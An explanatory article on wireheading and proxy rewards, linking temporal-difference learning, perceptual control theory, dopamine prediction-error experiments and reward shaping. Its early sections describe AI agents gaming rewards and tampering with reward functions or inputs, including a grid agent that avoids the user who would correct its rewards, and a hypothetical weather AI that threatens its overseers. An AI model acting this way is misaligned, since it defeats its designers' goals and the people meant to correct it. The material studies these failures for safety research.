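# Wireheading and proxy rewards in temporal-difference and control-theoretic models of agents

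## What do reward, value, wireheading and control of perception mean?

An agent, whether animal or machine, is wireheading when it takes control of the signal that measures how well it is doing, instead of doing well. In the best-known case, rats could press a button that sent current through electrodes into their brains, and AISafety.info recounts that some kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. AI researchers worry about the same behaviour in software, where the signal is a number in a computer and a capable enough program might find a way to change it.

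Two theories bear on when wireheading should occur. Temporal-difference learning, a branch of reinforcement learning, describes agents that learn from reward and from their own predictions of reward. Control theory describes agents that act to keep a sensed quantity near a chosen level. The theories differ on what an agent is trying to achieve, and so on what it would gain by wireheading.

### Reward, return and value

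In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that repeatedly senses its situation, called the state, and acts on it. At each step, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, from which it learns. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

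*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent walks around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

An agent that looked only one step ahead would never set out for a diamond on the far side of the grid, since the walk itself pays nothing. What the agent tries to make large is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

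$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

The return lies in the future, so the agent has to estimate it. Value is the agent's learned prediction of the total reward, discounted as above, that will follow from a state or an action. The square beside a diamond may give no reward and still have a high value. Temporal-difference learning corrects these predictions by comparing each one with what comes next. The temporal-difference error is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the agent had predicted. Many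 agents have a separate part, the critic, that learns values and uses them to judge the agent's behaviour. Much of the argument about wireheading depends on distinguishing reward, which the agent receives, from value, which the agent estimates and can get wrong.

Agents also differ in how they choose actions. A model-free agent uses the values, or simply the policy, that it learned from past experience. A model-based agent keeps a model of where each action leads and how much reward each place gives, and uses it to work out the results of plans it has never tried. For example, suppose a rat is in a maze with two left-or-right turns and four boxes at the ends, which hold (from left to right) 0, 4, 2 and 3 pieces of food. After enough runs, either kind of rat goes left and then right, for the 4. The experimenter then puts the rat directly in that box, where it finds only one piece. A model-based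 rat updates that entry in its model and on the next run turns right twice, for the 3. A model-free rat goes left again, because being put in the box did not change the high value it had stored for the first left turn. It may need many disappointing runs before it stops. This difference matters for wireheading because an agent that plans can foresee a trick it has never tried, while a model-free agent has to discover it by chance first.

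Psychologists have older terms for some of these ideas. A reinforcer is an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever led to it. Food is a primitive, or primary, reinforcer because it works on a hungry cat without any training. The sound of a tin opening is a learned reinforcer, also called secondary or conditioned. Once a cat has eaten from tins, the sound comes to predict food, and the cat may learn to do things that bring the sound about. Money works on people in much the same way. In an artificial agent, the programmed reward corresponds to the food, and a state that the agent has learned to value corresponds to the sound.

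### Holding a perception steady

Control theory starts from devices such as the thermostat. In the 1960s William Powers, a control engineer, turned it into a theory of psychology, which he named perceptual control theory. According to this theory, organisms use behaviour to control their perceptions.

*Control blindness*, a paper in this tradition, illustrates the basic loop with a shower. The perception is how warm the water feels to the bather, and the reference value, or set point, is how warm the bather wants it to be. The difference between them is the error. The error leads the bather to turn the hot handle, which changes the water temperature and therefore the perception, until the error is almost gone. If the boiler falters, the bather adjusts the handle again. Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, counts only two independent variables in such a loop, the reference signal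 and the disturbance. The full theory has many loops, arranged in layers and all running at once.

A loop of this kind has a different aim from a reward maximiser, an idealised agent that chooses whatever it expects to yield the most reward. A higher number is always better for the maximiser. For the bather, water can be too hot or too cold, and at the right temperature there is nothing left to correct. The Psychologist uses the example of blood glucose, which the body holds at a certain level. A sugary meal disturbs that level, and the resulting error in effect brings itself back to zero. One can recast the loop as a maximiser by making its reward the negative of the size of its error, but that reward can never rise above zero, whereas a count of diamonds on an ever larger grid has no such ceiling.

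Watching only the actions is therefore a poor way to find out what a control system is doing. *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control* points out that under negative feedback we can predict the states but not the actions that achieve them, because the actions are directed by a discrepancy that keeps changing. The bather turns the handle one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday to get the same warmth. Strictly, the loop steadies the bather's perception of the warmth, and it steadies the water's temperature only to the extent that the perception tracks it.

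### Reward hacking and two kinds of tampering

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward. This reward stands in for the designer's goal (or, in an animal shaped by evolution, for reproductive success), but an agent can get the reward without achieving the goal. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) repeats a common example, a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt. The robot can avoid the loss by cleaning the room, but also by closing its eyes and leaving the dirt there.

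Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward signal or its measurement. Everitt and colleagues prefer to call it "reward tampering", and their rocks and diamonds example shows how it differs from other reward hacking.

If the designer reverses the signs by mistake, so that each rock earns 1 and each diamond earns −1, an agent can score well by filling the goal area with rocks instead of the diamonds the designer wanted. The agent has exploited a badly chosen reward without interfering with anything. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming the reward function.

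The reward formula can also be part of the world, where the agent can change it. In one version of the grid, two tiles hold the rewards for a rock and for a diamond, and each reward flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. The initial settings are wrong and favour rocks. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both rewards to what the designer intended. A reward maximiser earns the most by avoiding the user, flipping the diamond reward to +1, leaving the rock reward unchanged, and collecting everything. A rock and a diamond in the goal area then earn 2, where the intended formula would give 0. This strategy is reward-function tampering. Avoiding the user counts as part of the tampering because the designer was relying on the user to correct the rewards.

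Input tampering corrupts the information the reward function receives but leaves the function itself unchanged. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by stepping on a certain tile. After adding four, it walks to the goal area and receives the maximum reward without having moved any real diamonds. A self-driving car would also be tampering with its input if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to make it appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

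A better formula fixes the swapped signs, but it doesn't help against an agent that can rewrite the formula or block its inputs. Nothing in the grid distinguishes tampering from honest work, since stepping on a tile is a move like any other. Everitt and colleagues accept that the ordinary description of states, actions and rewards cannot settle whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Settling that also requires specifying which part of the world is the reward function and what the designer took for granted. The standard theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by convention, treating the computation of reward as outside the agent and beyond its power to change at will, even when both are in the same body or machine. That convention may not hold in a real body or machine.

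### Where authors draw the border

In *Defining AI wireheading*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. He counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its own reward counter, alters the wire that feeds the counter, or threatens the people who decide what goes down the wire. He also counts it as wireheading if the AI takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. But if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does go up, and Armstrong does not think this is wireheading, although nobody wanted it.

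By Armstrong's test, an agent wireheads if it takes control of the measuring system instead of improving the thing measured, and the measuring system is much smaller than that thing. Carbon dioxide fails the test because it acts on the whole atmosphere. The domes pass, but if they grew and merged until a single dome enclosed the planet, they would stop passing at some point along the way. Armstrong accepts this vague boundary. The test also depends on what people wanted. If they cared only about a high score in a game, an agent that seized the scoring system would be doing its job.

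Majha and colleagues sort cases by which part of the agent's machinery it corrupts.

| What the agent corrupts | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number it receives with the highest one possible |
| Reward function | Rewrites the rule so that every state earns the maximum |
| Observations | Feeds itself the best-paying observation, or rewrites the process that produces observations |
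| Beliefs | Edits its stored picture of the world, or rewrites the routine that updates the picture |

Not every agent has a reason to do all of these. An agent gains from corrupting its observations only if its reward depends on them. A robot rewarded for believing the room is clean gains nothing by closing its eyes, provided it updates its beliefs sensibly, but it might gain by editing the belief. Majha and colleagues conjecture that every other conflict between an agent's goals and its designer's is specification gaming, their name for exploiting flaws in the reward function. Their example is a boat-racing program that circled one spot to collect points and never finished the course. Armstrong also leans toward calling this specification gaming, but only because the game's world is so small. In a rich city-building game, Armstrong thinks, circling for points would look much more like wireheading.

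These definitions classify the domes differently. For Majha and colleagues, an agent that acts only on the state of the world does not wirehead. A dome is part of the world, so it counts as wireheading only if the air around a barometer belongs to the observation, and they admit that the boundary between state and observation is hard to draw. Everitt and colleagues would probably call the domes input tampering, because the readings no longer track the weather in the way the designer assumed.

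Other writers use different criteria for wireheading. A commenter on the post *clarifying wireheading terminology* would group together several kinds of interference that the post lists separately, arguing that one design would prevent them all. AISafety.info records a looser usage in which a powerful AI told to make people happy "wireheads" them by giving them heroin.

### The word

James Olds and Peter Milner published their electrode experiments on rats in 1954, before the word "wirehead" appeared, and science fiction took up the idea. Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers", which SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* dates to January 1969, centres on an addict of electrical brain stimulation. People often credit the story with coining "wirehead", but that may be wrong. In the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed through the story (under its later title, "Death by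 Ecstasy") reported finding only "current addiction" there, and "wirehead" in another Niven story, from 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but nobody in the thread produced the passage. When Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) reported on Armstrong's definition, it traced the term to Niven's novels without discussing these doubts.

AI researchers adopted both the word "wireheading" and the example of the rat. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the bar the rat presses to the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets a reinforcement learning agent raise the reward it observes. Hibbard finds the analogy precise, but only for agents that have a reward signal.

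## How does a learned reinforcer get its power from a primitive one?

The sound of a tin opening works on a cat because the cat has come to predict food from it. Temporal-difference learning gives an exact rule for how such a prediction forms. In the simplest version, called TD(0), an agent leaves a state $s$, receives a reward $r$ (often zero) and arrives in a new state $s'$. It then computes the TD error, written $\delta$:

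$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value the agent had given to the old state, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. A positive error means that things turned out better than the agent predicted. The agent then corrects the old prediction by a fraction of the error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explains why it helps to look only one step ahead. An animal that waited for all its future rewards before checking a prediction would meanwhile have to remember which predictions needed changing. TD(0) uses the value of the next state in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet, so the animal can correct its prediction at once.

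### One error trains both predictions and actions

Values don't move a muscle. An actor-critic agent therefore pairs its critic with an actor, which holds the policy, and uses the same error to train both. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the two uses. If the error is positive, the critic was too pessimistic about the old state and raises its value. The action also turned out better than the average for that state, so the actor becomes more likely to choose it again. In a simple version, the actor keeps a preference $p(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state and adjusts it with its own learning rate $\beta$:

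$$p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \beta\,\delta$$

Reward enters the actor's rule only through the error $\delta$. Suppose a rat presses a lever and a tone sounds. No food comes, but the tone has a value of 0.5, while standing at the lever has a value of 0. With no discounting, the error is $0 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, as large as half a unit of food would have produced, so the actor strengthens the press by the same amount in either case. In this sense, a cue whose appearance raises value reinforces the act that produced it. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, accordingly matches reward to what psychologists call primary reward, and value to secondary reward.

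Learned reinforcement also solves the problem of identifying a mistake when its consequences come later. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and reach the dead end only many steps later, with no obvious way to tell which turn was wrong. Once the rat has learned the value of each place in the maze, the prediction error occurs at the wrong turn, when the rat steps from a better place into a worse one.

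### A tone, a light and some food

In this example, a tone sounds, a light replaces it, and food worth 1 follows the light. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the values of the tone and the light both start at 0. After three trials, the experimenter stops giving food. The table shows the two errors on each trial and the resulting values.

| Trial | Food | Error when the light replaces the tone | Error when the light ends | Tone's new value | Light's new value |
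|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | No | +0.375 | −0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |
| 5 | No | −0.25 | −0.438 | 0.563 | 0.219 |
| 6 | No | −0.344 | −0.219 | 0.391 | 0.109 |
| 7 | No | −0.281 | −0.109 | 0.25 | 0.055 |
| 8 | No | −0.195 | −0.055 | 0.152 | 0.027 |

On the first trial, only the light gains value. The light had no value yet when it came on, so none could pass back to the tone. The tone starts to gain value on the second trial.

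On trial 4 the food no longer comes, yet the tone's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6875. When the light comes on, it is still worth 0.875, which is more than the tone had led the agent to predict, and the agent can't yet know that the food won't follow. The missing food then lowers only the light's value. On trial 5, the light's lower value reduces the tone's value too. Both values keep falling, and by the tenth trial without food they are below 0.01. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

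Actions can also persist after the food stops. Suppose that the rat turns on the tone in every trial by pressing a lever, and that the state of being at the lever also starts with a value of 0. Applying the same arithmetic one step further back gives errors at the tone's onset of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.0625 on the first three trials without food. Because these errors are positive, the actor keeps strengthening the press. The error turns negative on the fourth trial, and the press begins to weaken. With a longer chain of cues, the weakening would begin later.

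A learned reinforcer can thus teach new predictions and new acts for a while even when no food follows, but each such trial lowers its value. Food enters the rule as $r$, which neither update changes, so it still counts as 1 after a thousand deliveries. Once the light fully predicts the food, the food stops producing an error. This is not extinction, because the food still maintains the light's value and would produce an error of 1 again if it came unpredicted.

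Real primitive reinforcers are less constant than that, since food is worth little to an animal that has just eaten. Dayan discusses an experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence for a food pellet. The experimenters then tested them without pellets, when some were hungry and others full. The full rats performed the second action, the one nearest the food, much less than the hungry rats did, but they performed the first just as often. They cut back on the first action only if they had earlier eaten some of the pellets while full. Dayan's model therefore includes a hard-wired evaluator of primary rewards, which responds immediately to the animal's needs, and learned values, some of which adjust to those needs only through experience. Unlike the tone in the table, a primitive reinforcer can lose its value after a meal and regain it when the animal is hungry again,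 without any relearning.

### Second-order conditioning and blocking

The tone in the example preceded food indirectly, but in second-order conditioning a cue gains value without ever preceding food. Suppose a light is paired with food until its value is 1, and then the food stops and a tone is played before the light. On the first of these new trials, the error at the light's onset is 1, which raises the tone's value from 0 to 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.5. The light's value falls to 0.5 on the same trial because no food follows it. On the second trial the two values are equal, so the tone's value doesn't change, and it declines on later trials. At this learning rate, the tone's value never exceeds half the light's original value.

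An older theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, also has animals learn from prediction errors, but it has trouble with sequences like this one. In an interview with Middlebrooks, *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (2024), the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri explains that the older model treated the whole trial as a single moment. If a trial with a tone and a light ends without food, such a model produces only a negative prediction error. TD learning tracks time within the trial, so it produces a positive error at the light and a negative error afterwards.

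In blocking, a cue repeatedly comes before food but gains no value. Schultz and colleagues describe a rat that has learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and continues to give the food. Later the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. In the TD model, this happens because the prediction is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The light has a value of 1 and the new sound has a value of 0, so the prediction is 1. The food is also worth 1, so the error is 0 and the sound's value does not change. If the experimenter doubled the food when introducing the sound, the error would be 1 and the sound would gain value. Pairing a cue with reward is therefore not enough to make it a learned reinforcer, which is one reason to doubt that an agent must come to value the workings of its own reward signal.

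### Dopamine cells and the prediction error

In the 1990s, researchers found that this rule matched recordings from the brain. Experimenters had recorded single midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine in awake monkeys working for fruit juice. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice should have come. Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells.

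Schultz and colleagues interpreted the firing rate as the TD error added to a steady background rate. Unexpected juice gives a positive error, expected juice gives no error, and missing juice gives a negative one. The timing of the firing also closely matched the TD error. When the juice was missing, firing dipped more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger the dip, so the cells' input had to include some record of when the juice was due. When experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the cells again responded to it with a burst of firing.

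To get the timing right, the model relied on the assumption that each cue is split into a series of signals, one for each moment since the cue began, each with its own weight in the prediction. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how brains keep track of a stimulus in this way, and much of the later dispute has been about this assumption. Schultz and colleagues also noted that a single error signal carries no information about what kind of reward has arrived, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

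Blocking can test whether a dopamine burst moves from juice to light because of prediction error or only because the two are paired. The added cue comes before the reward on every trial, but the animal already expects the reward, so there is no error to learn from. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) reports recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys during a blocking procedure. The monkeys learned about new stimuli, and the cells began responding to them, mainly when the cells had registered an error at the time of the reward. Pairing a stimulus with a reward the monkey already expected had much less effect.

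These findings were still correlations. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried adding a prediction error artificially. They used optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so a laser can switch them on through an implanted fibre. Over about two weeks, their rats learned that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. For four more days, a flashing light came on with the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. Ordinarily, the sound blocks learning about the light.

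In one group, the laser made dopamine cells fire for a second each time the sugar water arrived. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, and another received the laser with the sugar water but lacked the gene that lets the virus work. The day after training, the experimenters presented the light alone, without sugar water. On the first presentation, rats that had received the stimulation with their sugar water spent more time in the port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and averaged over three presentations, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

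A further experiment resembled trial 4 of the tone and the light. Rats had learned that a sound predicted sugar water, and the experimenters then replaced the sugar water with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound, but rats kept responding much more if a laser made their dopamine cells fire when the water arrived. The result was similar when the port delivered nothing, and this time the stimulated rats still spent more time in the port the next day, with the laser off. In terms of the TD rule, the laser supplied an artificial positive error where the real one would have been negative, so the sound kept its learned value for longer.

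Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the laser had instead made the sugar water itself more attractive. They stimulated rats while the animals drank one of two flavours they liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This makes an artificial error the more likely explanation. But these experiments show only that a burst of dopamine at the time of reward causes learning about the cue before it, which other theories of dopamine also predict.

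### Working backwards from the reward

The best-developed of these rivals comes from Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. It proposes that an animal that receives food looks back through memory for what came before, whereas on the TD account the animal hears the tone and learns what will follow. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor", for adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this model, dopamine signals that an event is worth finding the cause of. Food has that status from the start, and a cue gains it once the animal learns that the cue leads to food.

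Looking forwards and looking backwards can give very different numbers. Suppose a bell rings ten times a day and food comes once, always after a bell. The chance of food given a bell is only 10%, but the chance that a bell came before the food is 100%. The animal needs the forward figure to decide what to do, and it can get it from the backward one with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue}) = P(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

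For the bell, that is $1 \times 1/10$. The backward figure changes only when a reward arrives, because it is calculated by looking back from a reward.

Jeong and colleagues ran simulations in which ANCCR also reproduced blocking and several other findings that people had taken as support for TD errors. They then designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, using a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where the evidence for TD errors was strongest. All eleven results favoured ANCCR. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in every mouse, whereas on the TD account it should shrink a little, because the first drops are the most surprising and the mice then come to expect sugar water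 in that place.

Two of the tests used one cue, then another, then sugar water, the same arrangement as the tone, the light and the food. TD(0) predicts that the response to the later cue will develop first, as the light's value did on trial 1. In the mice, the responses to the two cues grew together and separated only later. The experimenters also suppressed dopamine cells in some mice from the start of the later cue until the reward. With that much suppression, their TD simulation learned nothing and gave a strongly negative response to the earlier cue. All the real mice learned, and each developed a positive dopamine response to the earlier cue.

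The dopamine response also departed from TD learning during extinction. When the sugar water stopped, the mice gave up licking in response to the cue, but their dopamine response to it stayed positive long afterwards. In TD learning, the cue's value should have fallen to zero at about the same time as the licking. According to ANCCR, the response persisted because mice revise their memory of what precedes a reward only when a reward arrives.

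Jeong and colleagues conceded, however, that a TD model depends on what one assumes the animal treats as a state, and that nobody can rule out every possible assumption. They regard this flexibility as a weakness because it makes the TD account hard to refute. It also meant that supporters of TD could reply by assuming different states.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The reply came from experiments that added extra rewards. In an earlier study of this kind (*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*), Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) gave rats two cues for two different foods and also delivered one of the foods without any cue. The rats lost interest specifically in the cue for that food, and a model of causal learning fitted their dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

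*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. ANCCR, as Jeong and colleagues first stated it, has trouble explaining this difference. It looks backwards from rewards to cues, and the extra rewards lower the share of rewards that come after the original cue whether or not they are announced, so the cue should weaken in both cases. TD learning can explain the difference if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the original cue is a smaller improvement when it appears. If another cue announces the extra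 rewards, that cue gains the value instead, and the value of the time between trials stays the same.

*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, concluded that the results reaffirmed the TD account "against recent challenges". It endorsed a version of TD that computes errors from what the animal believes is happening in the task. The simpler TD(0) model of a tone and a light does not include those beliefs.

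Namboodiri's group answered in January 2026 with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, rewards that follow the new cue help to preserve the old one, and ANCCR can accommodate the results of Qian and colleagues. This is plausible, and the group sees signs of it in both laboratories' data, but it adds an assumption to the model.

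The same paper reports an experiment on extinction. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. For some mice, the experimenters then played only tone A, without reward, until the mice stopped licking. For others, they mixed the unrewarded A trials with B trials that were still rewarded. Later, all the mice heard both tones without reward, and finally the experimenters restored the original rewards for both tones. Mice that had heard only tone A during the first extinction phase started responding to it again within a few trials. Mice that had kept receiving rewards after B relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine when those rewards arrived preserved the memory of A.

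This evidence suggests that ordinary extinction suppresses what an animal learned about a cue without erasing it. In the table's calculations, by contrast, a TD(0) agent has to relearn almost from scratch once the values of the tone and the light have fallen back near zero. Some theories based on prediction errors avoid this problem by letting an animal assign training and extinction to different inferred contexts, so that the old value is still available when food returns. To test that idea, Jeong and colleagues gave another group of mice only unrewarded A trials at first, as in ordinary extinction, and only B trials, half of them rewarded, on later days. The later rewards still slowed the relearning of A, although the mice had stopped responding to A more than two days earlier. The context theories had predicted that A's old value would be protected by then.

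In TD learning, the learning rate $\alpha$ is usually chosen to fit the data, and nothing in the rule connects it to the time between trials. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) question this in a second paper from the group, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice for about an hour a day to expect sugar water after a brief tone. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average to learn. With ten minutes between trials, they needed only 8.8, so both groups learned in about the same total time.

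How quickly the mice learned seems to depend on the time between rewards, not the time between tones. When only half of the tones led to sugar water, the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. ANCCR predicts this, because it revises the association only when a reward arrives and gives each revision more weight when rewards are rare. The TD model that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce the pattern, and it fitted only approximately when they built the scaling in by hand. The proportion did not hold at the extreme of an hour between trials, where the mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

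Burke and colleagues also looked at the dip in dopamine when an expected reward is missing, which had made the 1997 interpretation so persuasive. In mice that received sugar water after half of the tones, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after about 107. In standard TD learning the two should develop together, because once the tone raises the prediction of reward, a missing reward falls short of that prediction.

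Both models have needed changes. The backward-looking account has to assume that mice confuse similar cues, and the TD account needs a richer set of states and probably a learning rate that depends on how often rewards come. Most of the evidence against TD comes from one laboratory and its collaborators, so independent replications would be very valuable. Namboodiri told Middlebrooks in 2024 that TD learning was still the most well-established view, and was teaching it to graduate students rather than ANCCR. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on therapy for autism and related conditions, presents ANCCR as one of several competing models of learning.

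In both TD(0) and ANCCR, a cue matters to an animal because of its connection with something that already mattered. They differ in how the connection ends. In TD(0) the cue loses its value when rewards stop following it, while in ANCCR the memory fades only when rewards arrive without the cue. Whatever brains turn out to do, the learned values of an artificial agent that runs TD(0) will follow the arithmetic in the example of the tone and the light, because its programmers gave it that rule.

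## What happens when a means is rewarded as if it were an end?

In the example of the tone and the light, only the food was part of the programmed reward, so the tone lost its value after the food stopped. If the programmer had also rewarded the tone, at half a point each time it sounded, the agent would have kept pressing the lever for it indefinitely, with or without food. Designers fairly often reward a means directly like this, and evolution seems to have done it too. Such rewards can help an agent a great deal or ruin its performance, depending on how they work.

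### Why reward a means at all?

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises against rewarding a means as if it were an end. In their view, the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, but not how. This is easy in chess, where a designer can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). The player then has reason to protect its queen only insofar as that helps it win.

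A reward given only for success teaches the agent almost nothing at first if success is rare or far off. An agent that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to succeed once, and until then it cannot tell good moves from bad ones. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress. Researchers call this reward shaping, borrowing "shaping" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who used it for teaching an animal a difficult behavior through a series of easier steps.

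Natural selection has a similar problem. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, but descendants come too late and too seldom for an animal to learn from them how to find food. Singh and colleagues studied this problem in simulation by separating fitness, which the experimenters cared about, from reward, which the agent learned from. They gave the same learning agent many different reward functions and looked for the one that led to the most fitness over the agent's lifetime.

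The first world was a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box closed again after about ten steps on average. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps. In another, it lived for 20,000, and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life.

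The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to the possible combinations of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. The best ones rewarded eating but also favoured opening a box. When food was available throughout, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box and slightly less than zero at other times. With this kind of reward, agents in the longer experiment spent the half of their lives without food running between the boxes and opening them, and they were ready when the food came. Agents with the best function that rewarded only eating mostly loitered near one box and waited for it to close.

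Under some of the other reward functions, the agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but spent too little time eating. The means, keeping the boxes open, had begun to displace the end, eating. The search rejected these reward functions because it scored them by meals eaten.

In the second world, the agent hunted for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. After each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the agent could see it only when standing on the same square. The agent planned its moves using a model that kept no record of where it had already looked. When Singh and colleagues rewarded it only for eating, the agent got stuck because the model kept predicting food where there had been some before, and it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function weighted actions the agent had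 not taken recently nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and with it the agent ate 408.7 worms.

These bonuses were primitive reinforcers, present from the start of the agent's life, and Singh and colleagues argue that curiosity is a primitive reinforcer in animals too. The evidence is against an influential older theory, which implied that curiosity was a learned reinforcer that animals acquired because exploring had led to things like food. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. The opportunity to explore also stays reinforcing without being repeatedly paired with something like food, as a learned reinforcer must be.

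By this reasoning, food and sex are also means, since they only predict reproductive success, though more directly than curiosity does. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to value only descendants. Built-in desires for intermediate things help only agents that lack that understanding, as all animals do.

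### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Singh and colleagues could reward means fairly safely because they tried thousands of reward functions and checked what each one led to. A designer who picks a bonus by intuition lacks that check. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On every lap, it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

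Klassen's university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simplified version with numbers. A bicycle is on a short road with four positions before the goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for each move forward, so a move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. The agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and if it does this for long enough, it will collect more than the 100 points at the goal.

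Now suppose the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back. Going forward then earns 2 points and going back loses 4, for a net loss of 2, the same loss the detour produced before the designer added any bonuses.

The repaired version is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

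$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On Klassen's road the four potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Potential works like height. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, and in the same way the bonuses around any loop add up to zero.

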